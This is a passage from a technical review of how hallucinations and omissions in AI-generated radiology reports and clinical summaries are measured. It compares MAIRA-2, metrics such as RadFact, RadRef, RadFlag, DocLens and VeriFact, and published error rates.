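In MIMIC-CXR, the reference often contains it, and a lucky guess then raises logical precision. In the experiment described earlier, Bannur and colleagues removed both the earlier study and the comparison section from MAIRA-2's inputs, which lowered precision by two points. They also tried removing only the earlier study (the image and its report) and keeping the comparison section, which indicates that an earlier study exists but not what was on it. The results are for the same 2,181 examinations, all of which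 had an earlier one for comparison.

| Version | Logical precision | Reports that mention a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | 52.6% | 85.6% |
| Trained and tested without the earlier study | 52.5% | 82.8% |
| Trained with the earlier study, tested without it | 51.5% | 72.9% |

The second version never received an earlier image or report, yet it made comparisons in more than four-fifths of its reports. Its logical precision was almost the same as the full model's, so this metric barely distinguishes a model given the earlier image from one without it. The second version's F1 score, averaged over CheXbert's 14 labels, was lower, at 40.0% compared with 43.7% for the full model. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the comparison section determines whether the model mentions change, but that the model needs the earlier image to describe the change correctly.

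Mentions of the side view follow the same pattern. Bannur and colleagues trained a version of their model without the side view but kept the technique section. This version still mentioned the side view in 38.2% of its reports, compared with 39.6% for the full model. Its precision was 60.4%, compared with 60.2% for the full model.

### Removing comparisons from the training reports

In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues tried to stop invented comparisons by editing the training data. They removed references to earlier studies from 103 reports by hand, then used these examples to develop two automatic methods. The first uses a classifier to find sentences that refer to an earlier study and GPT-3 to rewrite them. The second uses a model called GILBERT to label each word "keep" or "remove".

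GILBERT's deletions matched the hand edits better, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56, and it was cheaper to run. Across all of MIMIC-CXR, it reduced the number of keywords such as "unchanged" and "previous" from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords were harmless, as in "degenerative changes".

Deleting a comparison can also delete the finding. Removing "stable" from "Heart size is stable" leaves no description of the heart. A correct edit would say whether the heart is normal or enlarged, which may require the image. GILBERT sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

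Ramesh and colleagues then retrained CXR-RePaiR, which builds a report by retrieving existing reports or sentences that match the image. In the best setting, its BERTScore rose from 0.229 to 0.235. They illustrate the drop in invented comparisons with sample reports but give no count, so the size of the effect on generated reports is unclear.

A radiologist and two medical students removed comparisons with earlier exams from the reports used to test the system. This was necessary for a fair test because scoring against the original reports could have penalized a generator that had stopped guessing "unchanged".

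Later work tried other remedies. In the 2023 experiment described earlier, Quigley and colleagues deleted whole training sentences. In 2024, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one, to suppress invented references to earlier examinations. MAIRA-2 instead uses the real earlier study when there is one, which reduces invented comparisons but does not eliminate them.

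### MAIRA-2's precision and a radiologist's corrections

On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2's logical precision was 74.1%, but the thoracic radiologist who reviewed twenty of its drafts accepted 123 of their 135 sentences (91%). If those drafts had the same precision as the full test set, the reference reports entailed about 100 of the 135 sentences, and at least 23 of the sentences the radiologist accepted had no support in the reference.

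The published list of corrections suggests that even 91% understates how many sentences were true. Of the 25 corrections, 12 added a missing sentence. Three added detail to a sentence that was true but incomplete. For example, one added a compression fracture to a mention of degenerative changes in the spine. Two changed only the wording. The remaining eight fixed sentences that were wrong or too specific, about 6% of the sentences reviewed. One of these eight removed an invented comparison, "Bilateral infiltrates have improved".

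The 91% and the 74.1% are not strictly comparable, for several reasons:

- The radiologist reviewed twenty randomly chosen reports, while the precision covers all 1,231 test reports.
- The radiologist asked whether a sentence needed a clinically necessary edit. RadFact requires strict entailment, including details of size and change.
- The radiologist saw MAIRA-2's draft while reading the image and may have accepted wording that an independent reader would not have chosen.
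- The review was not independent of the reference. After making a first set of corrections, the radiologist read the reference report and made any further edits it suggested.
- The review software showed the images at lower quality than a hospital viewer.
- Llama 3 makes mistakes as a judge, as described earlier.

The second reason probably explains part of the gap. A draft that reports "small effusion" where the reference has only "effusion" fails RadFact's test, but a radiologist who sees a small effusion on the image has no reason to change it. The twenty cases were also fairly simple, with a median of two abnormalities per report, so the acceptance rate may be lower for patients in intensive care.

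### Chest CT as a check on the reference

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* tests the radiologists' own reports more independently. It covers 478 emergency patients in Seoul with fever or respiratory symptoms who each had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. Three thoracic radiologists rated the original report and five generated reports for each patient, without knowing which was which.

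The raters found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the original reports, compared with 24.5% for MAIRA-2 and 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial generator.

Such misses could lower a generator's measured precision. CT found a pleural effusion in 202 patients. The original X-ray reports mentioned it in 87 of them, and AIRead's reports mentioned it in 138. AIRead also reported 22 effusions that CT did not confirm, so 138 of its 160 reported effusions (86%) were correct. The original reports mentioned only 94 effusions, including seven that CT did not confirm. Used as references, they could support at most 94 of AIRead's 160 (59%), and at least 51 correct statements would have been counted as errors.

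This is an extreme case. CT can show effusions too small to see on an X-ray, and the original reports were very short, with a median of five words. A strike by junior doctors had also increased the radiologists' workload during part of the study. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which develops AIRead. Even so, the calculation shows that a generator can lose precision by detecting more than the radiologist did.

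### Why one study finds 17% and another 74%

In the same emergency study, raters marked a hallucination in 248 of 1,425 ratings of MAIRA-2's reports (17.4%). The 19.2% given earlier is for a subgroup of 120 patients with original reports by board-certified radiologists. The study defines a hallucination as information that no one could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier study, a reference to a side view, the patient's history or an unsupported measurement.

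This definition of hallucination is narrow. It excludes an invented effusion, because a frontal X-ray can show effusions, and the raters scored such errors separately. All five models received only the frontal image. The rates for the other four were 12.3% for MedVersa, 11.0% for Lingshu, 5.4% for MedGemma and 0.3% for AIRead.

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*. They showed seven models 180 single images, divided equally between X-ray, CT and MRI, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. They showed each model every image twice, once with clinical information and once without. Most of the models were general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The researchers used them between December 2024 and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

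Von der Stück and colleagues found that 74.4% of the models' 2,520 answers contained a hallucination, which they defined as a finding absent from the image or a mistake about the type of image or the part of the body. Nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings. The rate for X-rays alone was 73.9%, and individual models ranged from 51.7% (Gemini 2.0) to 82.8% (Perplexity AI). Giving the models clinical information lowered the overall rate from 81.4% to 67.4%, but they then often relied on the text instead of the image.

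The two studies counted different errors, so their results don't show that MAIRA-2 hallucinates about a quarter as often as these models. Only the second study counted invented effusions. The first counted invented comparisons, which are not among the errors the second defines. The models also had different tasks, writing a report in one study and giving a diagnosis in the other.

### Radiologists who judge drafts against the image

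Schwartz and colleagues also tested metrics against radiologists' readings of the image. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. For each study, they saw the X-ray and two unlabeled reports in random order, the original and a generated one. Half of the generated reports came from MAIRA-2 and half from LLaVA-Rad. The radiologists marked false findings and omissions in both reports.

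The table shows how well several metrics ranked the 100 generated reports by false findings. Each figure is the percentage of report pairs that the metric and the reader put in the same order. Guessing would give 50% on average.

| Metric | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| BERTScore | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| RadFact | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| GREEN | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4 | 62.7 |
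| The other reader's counts | 71.0 | 57.5 |

RadFact's result is not significantly better than guessing for either reader. On ReXVal, where radiologists judged candidates against the reference report, it ranked 76.9% of pairs correctly by false findings. Incomplete references may not explain the drop, because CRIMSON also uses the reference and did well with both readers. CRIMSON evaluates only abnormal findings, so RadFact's sensitivity to unmentioned normal findings may explain part of it. The ReXVal pairs were also candidates for the same image, whereas these pairs mix different patients.

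The readers' instructions also differed from RadFact's rules. The readers ignored comparisons with earlier studies and recorded a wrong side or severity as an omission, whereas RadFact counts an unsupported comparison or a wrong side against precision. The study therefore provides no evidence on invented comparisons, and even if RadFact applied its rules perfectly, it could rank some reports differently from the readers.

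The two readers did not agree well with each other either. The intraclass correlation for one reader's total error count was only 0.21 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.33), where 1 is perfect reliability. Averaging the two readers' counts raised it to 0.35. Readers who check the image avoid the reference report's errors but introduce their own, and averaging only two readers removes little of that variation.

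### Replacing the reference with estimates from the image

RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, can score a draft before any radiologist has written a report. Its scoring rule, described earlier, needs an estimated probability for each of 69 findings. To obtain one, the vision-language model MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions about the image, for example whether an effusion is present and whether the chest is free of effusion:

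probability of the finding = (P(yes, present) + 1 − P(yes, free of it)) / 2

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first question and 0.1 for the second, the estimate is 0.90. Some models tend to answer "yes" to everything. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 for both questions, the estimate would be 0.50, which is correct because those answers are uninformative.

A second model, RadVLM-7B, then writes five descriptions of the image without being asked about any particular finding. If four of the five mention an effusion, RadRef raises its estimate to at least 0.80. GPT-4o-mini reads the draft and marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned. The final score gives more weight to findings relevant to the indication and to estimates far from 0.50, and is divided by a maximum calculated for that image.

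In one case, the radiologist reported a possible effusion, which had an estimate of 0.80. MAIRA-2's draft left out the effusion and instead reported a widened mediastinum, which had an estimate of 0.36. RadRef scored the radiologist's report 0.20 and the draft 0.04.

A separate score, RadRef-FF, counts only likely false findings, which are those that the draft asserts and the image model scores below 0.25. It would not count the widened mediastinum. In comparisons between the two reports on each image, RadRef-FF's rank correlation with the readers' false-finding counts was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for a count of the findings that a report asserts. Across the 100 generated reports, RadRef-FF agreed with the first reader on 53.4% of pairs and with the second on 61.7%, so it is far from a substitute for a radiologist.

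RadRef can also compare the radiologist's report with the draft. A reference-based metric cannot do this fairly because the radiologist's report is the reference, so the metric would compare it with itself. RadRef ranked the two reports in the same order as the readers in 63.0% of the studies.

RadRef's weak point is its image model. MedGemma-27B had a confident false-negative rate of 17.5% and a confident false-positive rate of 12.5%. An estimate counts as confident if it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. A confident error makes RadRef penalise a correct statement or reward a false one. Schwartz and colleagues measured these rates against findings in radiologists' reports, so the rates depend on those reports being right. With the smaller MedGemma-4B, RadRef ranked ReXVal candidates no better than chance.

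RadRef does not check side, severity or change over time, so it would accept an effusion reported on the wrong side and cannot verify that a finding is "unchanged". The image model may also have been trained on MIMIC-CXR reports, in which case it could share biases with the generator it is supposed to check.

### A classifier trained on altered reports

Another approach is to train a classifier to decide whether a sentence fits an image. Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, made training data by altering reports from the Indiana University collection. They added a sentence about a new finding, exchanged one finding for another, or reversed a finding, for example from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax". CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared numerical form, converted each image and each sentence into 512 numbers. A simple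 classifier then learned to use the combined 1,024 numbers to label the sentence as real or fake.

The classifier labeled 84.2% of test sentences correctly. Labeling every sentence as real would have been correct for about 72% of them. Most errors involved negations or complex descriptions, which are common in radiology reports.

An added sentence is labeled fake because the original report does not mention the finding it describes, but the patient may still have that finding. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore learn to reject true statements that radiologists tend to leave out.

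Mahmood and colleagues used the classifier to delete suspect sentences from 198 generated reports, then measured the reports' similarity to the radiologists' versions. Sixty reports became more similar, 55 did not change and 83 became less similar. They report this as a 16.1% improvement in quality, but their formula counts unchanged reports as improvements. More of the artificially altered reports also got worse than better, with 1,548 becoming less similar and 1,105 more similar.

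### Comparing repeated drafts from the same generator

A third kind of check uses neither the reference nor a separate image model. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, have the generator write several reports on the same image and look for statements that it does not make consistently. The method has four steps:

1. The generator writes one draft at a low temperature.
2. It writes ten more reports at a higher temperature, so that they vary.
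3. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the draft.
4. RadFlag flags sentences whose support falls below a threshold.

For MedVersa, RadFlag flagged a sentence if fewer than six of the ten reports supported it. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold using 300 calibration reports, aiming to keep wrongly flagged sentences to about 5%. They then tested the method on 208 other reports.

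| MedVersa sentences | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully entailed by the reference | 147 | 375 |
| Entailed by the reference | 54 | 852 |

RadFlag flagged 201 sentences, of which 73% lacked full support in the reference, but it caught only 28% of all such sentences. About 31% of the sentences it did not flag were also unsupported. RadFlag is more useful for choosing which drafts to review first. The 57 drafts with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences each, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. RadFlag did best on medical devices, where it flagged 54 unsupported sentences and only 9 supported ones. For the pleura, the lining around the lungs, it flagged 9 unsupported sentences and 7 supported ones.

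RadFlag flags sentences without a reference report, but Zhang and colleagues need one to test it. They count a sentence as a hallucination if GPT-4 finds that the reference does not fully entail it, so some of the 147 sentences may be true. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with clinicians' on 84% of 547 sentences. GPT-4 also performs RadFlag's own check, so it may make the same mistakes in both roles and make RadFlag look more accurate than it is.

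RadFlag relies on the assumption that a generator is less consistent when it is wrong. This may not hold for errors the generator learned from its training data. A model that has learned to write "unchanged" for almost every patient will probably do so in most of the ten reports, and RadFlag will count the repetition as support.

RadFlag's instructions make invented comparisons even harder to catch. If a draft sentence refers to an earlier examination and a sampled report does not, GPT-4 must label the sentence partially entailed, which RadFlag counts as support. "Effusion, unchanged" can therefore pass even if all ten sampled reports mention only an effusion. The test would have revealed little about this problem, because Zhang and colleagues favoured reports with few or no references to earlier examinations when selecting data.

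## The same check in clinical notes and summaries

Language models also draft notes from recorded consultations and summarise hospital stays from the patient's record. The input in these tasks is text, so a judge can use it as the premise, and any statement that the transcript or record does not entail is unfaithful to the model's input. An X-ray is an image, so RadFact instead uses the reference report as the premise, which was written by another author and was not given to the generator.

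Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a cough, a penicillin allergy and a recent holiday. The model's note mentions all three, but the doctor's note leaves out the holiday. A check against the transcript accepts all three, but a check against the doctor's note wrongly flags the holiday as invented.

Some studies of clinical text use a reference anyway. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) defines a hallucination in discharge instructions as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails.

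### DocLens: one check against each text

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, use both premises. Their scores apply to visit notes written from conversations, radiology impressions written from findings sections, and shortened versions of patients' questions. GPT-4 splits the draft and the clinician's reference into single claims, and the generator must cite the input sentences behind each statement. Two of the four scores, claim recall and claim precision, have the same formulas as logical recall and logical precision. The other two check the draft against its input, which RadFact does not do:

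- citation recall: the share of draft statements that their cited input sentences jointly entail
- citation precision: the share of citations that their statement needs or that support it alone

Xie and colleagues treat claim precision as a measure of conciseness, assuming that the reference contains only information worth including. The remark about the holiday would lower claim precision but not citation recall, provided the model cited the right line. RadFact cannot distinguish true but unnecessary statements from invented ones in this way. But citation recall also penalizes true statements with missing or wrong citations.

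To validate claim recall, Xie and colleagues recruited five medical experts and assigned three to each pair of drafts. The experts saw the reference note and estimated what share of its claims each draft entailed. In the physical examination section, claim recall with GPT-4 as judge had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with their estimates, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L recall. In the assessment and plan section, the correlations were 0.64 and −0.31.

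These gaps overstate the usual difference between the metrics, because the experts judged only pairs of drafts that the two metrics ranked in opposite order. The experts also did not assess the citation scores, so the study did not check the source-based half of DocLens against human judgment.

The choice of judge mattered here too. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 had correlations of 0.61 and 0.55 on the two sections, while the open model Mistral had 0.49 and 0.23. Mistral tended to count partial support as entailment. In one case, it labeled "unchanged" as entailed by a note that described a heart murmur but did not mention change.

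### VeriFact: statements against the patient's record

A hospital record is often too long to give to a judge whole. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, therefore split the record into facts as well as splitting the summary into statements. For each statement, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version, and Llama 3.1 70B chooses one of three verdicts:

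- supported: the facts fully bear out the statement
- not supported: the facts contradict the statement or support only part of it
- not addressed: the facts do not mention the matter

In one example, a summary attributes a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure. The verdict is "not supported" because the reason is wrong, even though the intubation did happen.

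The test used two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a clinician and one by Llama. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three labelling each one. The majority vote became the standard, and additional physicians settled 478 disputed cases.

On the Llama summaries, VeriFact agreed with this standard on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does better than the average clinician at this task, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a majority vote is less erratic than one clinician's label and so easier to match.

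Most of the agreement also concerns supported statements. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. Part of this drop is automatic, since the selection removes every statement that all three clinicians accepted. But if the figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, a single dissenter among three gives 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed that a statement lacked support. Clinicians often disagree about which statements are unfaithful to the source text, even when they have it available.

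VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians. Its agreement with the standard was about 79% after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts. Those clinicians had talked to patients and read notes from other wards, neither of which were in the dataset. A true statement could therefore lack support in the record, just as a true finding can be missing from a reference report. The record can also be wrong, for instance when a doctor copies an outdated entry into a new note, and VeriFact then treats the error as fact.

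Splitting also caused errors. One summary listed several tests, then several conditions for which they showed no evidence. The splitter paired tests with conditions and claimed that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye, which that scan could not show. Radiology reports contain similar lists, so a radiology splitter could make the same mistake.

### Hallucination and omission rates

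VeriFact does not look for omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked for both hallucinations and omissions. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

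| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row follows from the others. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which is true per error. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

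The two percentages have different denominators, so subtracting 3.45% from 100% does not give a recall. Many transcript sentences are small talk or repetition, and the doctors did not count leaving them out as an omission. If only a third of the sentences had been relevant, the notes would have omitted about 10% of the relevant ones. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which had used some of the tested prompts in its own product.

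*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist, states that published hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of this range comes from differences in the unit counted. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put a hallucination in about 35% of notes if the errors fell at random.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Of 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted relevant information and 10% contained an inaccuracy. They defined an inaccuracy as a statement that the original note contradicts or shows to be wrong, and a hallucination as one for which the note contains no correct value. These definitions roughly match the distinction between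 contradicted and unaddressed statements, which RadFact drops.

An emergency physician then scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The averages were 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations, the reverse of Asgari and colleagues' ordering for single errors. Different definitions may explain this, since Asgari and colleagues count a reversed fact as a hallucination, whereas Williams and colleagues would usually call it an inaccuracy. GPT-4 also produced 15 of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list by filling in words removed to protect the patient's identity, and a complete note would not have these gaps.

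Radiology also has tasks in which the model works from a source text, such as writing an impression from a findings section. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on German reports of mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. A radiology resident checked 100 summaries from each of four models against the original findings and consulted a neuroradiologist about discrepancies. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. Of the hallucinations, 45% involved the wrong side and 31% a wrong or invented vessel.

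These rates understate how many summaries contained a false or unsupported statement. The model gemma-2-9b gave the number of catheter passes in 56 summaries, and the readers judged the number completely correct in only 23. The breakdown of hallucinations lists only two errors about passes for this model, which leaves 31 numbers that were neither judged completely correct nor counted as hallucinations. Some of these may have been partly right or impossible to verify, but a number with no basis in the findings is a hallucination in the narrow sense.

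Omissions were more frequent. In 53 cases, the findings contained important additional information, such as a complication, and the models included it in only 25% to 38% of those cases. In one case, all four models omitted a bleed during the procedure and wrote that there had been no complications.

The automatic scores in this study compared the summaries with the radiologists' original impressions, some of which Eminovic and colleagues describe as incomplete. If the original impression also left out the bleed, this comparison could not have shown that the summary omitted it.

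### Why an omission is harder to define

A hallucination check tests the statements in a draft, so it can't detect omissions. Finding those requires someone to decide first what the draft should have contained, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries clinicians wrote. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences, indirectly reflected another 30.5%, and left out the rest. If recall were the share of source sentences that a summary entails, good summaries would score very low, and a model could reach 100% by copying the record.

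Readers also benefit from brevity. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were generated. They rated the generated ones lower for completeness but higher for conciseness, and total scores did not differ significantly.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, call omissions "matters of judgment" and try to make the judgement explicit. They work on summaries of what a patient tells a doctor, and split the conversation instead of the summary:

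1. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation.
2. It checks whether the summary contains each fact in full.
3. It proposes up to ten possible diagnoses.
4. It weights each missing fact by its importance to those diagnoses.

A critical fact receives a value of 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. A fact also receives 1/n if it is one of n facts that point to the same mechanism for or against a diagnosis. The method uses the highest of a fact's values as its weight and adds up the weights of all the missing facts. Pain and swelling in the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each has a weight of at least 0.5. A fact that is the only evidence for a rare infection has a weight of 1, because without it a doctor might not think of the infection.

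In one example, a summary for a tired, dizzy patient omitted five facts. Low haemoglobin had a weight of 1 and slightly reduced heart function had 0.5. A trip to Vermont, a fast-food meal and the absence of breathlessness had 0.1 each. The five weights add up to 1.8. The trip might be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, so how serious an omission is depends on the patient.

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89.3% of its importance grades. They may have agreed more often on importance because those grades were already filled in for them to confirm or change.

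Lin and colleagues instead infer importance from clinicians' past behaviour. Their model estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record, and a judge checks whether the draft covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. When GPT-5-mini judged importance directly, the average was 3.3. A model trained on clinicians' behaviour may rank important information too low if clinicians regularly forget to include it.

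Logical recall leaves the decision about what to include to the radiologist who wrote the reference report, but that is one person's choice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages per note in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1. In the collection with the higher average, 56% of discrepancies of any severity were missing facts. Some of these omissions were probably deliberate, since a concise note need not repeat everything in the transcript.

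### What carries over to radiology

Fox and colleagues made copies of accurate notes with one fact removed, added or altered, then asked language models to find problems, using eight versions of the instructions. Depending on the version, the models scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact, where guessing gives 50%. The models detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Two methods that did this found 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of intact notes.

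RadFact's recall already works this way, since it checks the reference statements one at a time. This is a better reason to split reports than agreement with radiologists' rankings, which can be matched by asking a capable model a single question. But a model should not necessarily list facts before it writes. When Asgari and colleagues added that step to note generation, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with having the model write the note directly.

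Importance grades also need written rules in both fields. In Fox and colleagues' study, two language models that graded the same details without a rubric had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18. With a rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set, though the change of models and items may explain some of the improvement. Radiologists disagree over significant errors, which suggests that a rubric would help them too.

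When part of a radiology generator's input is text, the generated report could be checked against that text instead of the reference report. A judge with the comparison section as its premise could have rejected MAIRA-2's "unchanged" aorta, even if the reference report had contained the same word. When an earlier image does exist, the text may not show whether anything has changed, and someone has to compare the images.

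VeriFact's high agreement figures do not apply to findings in an image, because its judge only compares one text with another. Citations do not transfer fully either, because a box on an X-ray shows a reader where to look, but a text-only judge cannot tell whether the box contains an effusion. Lin and colleagues' method needs a list of source sentences to rank by importance. For an X-ray, a model would first have to list everything visible in the image, which is the task the generator may get wrong.
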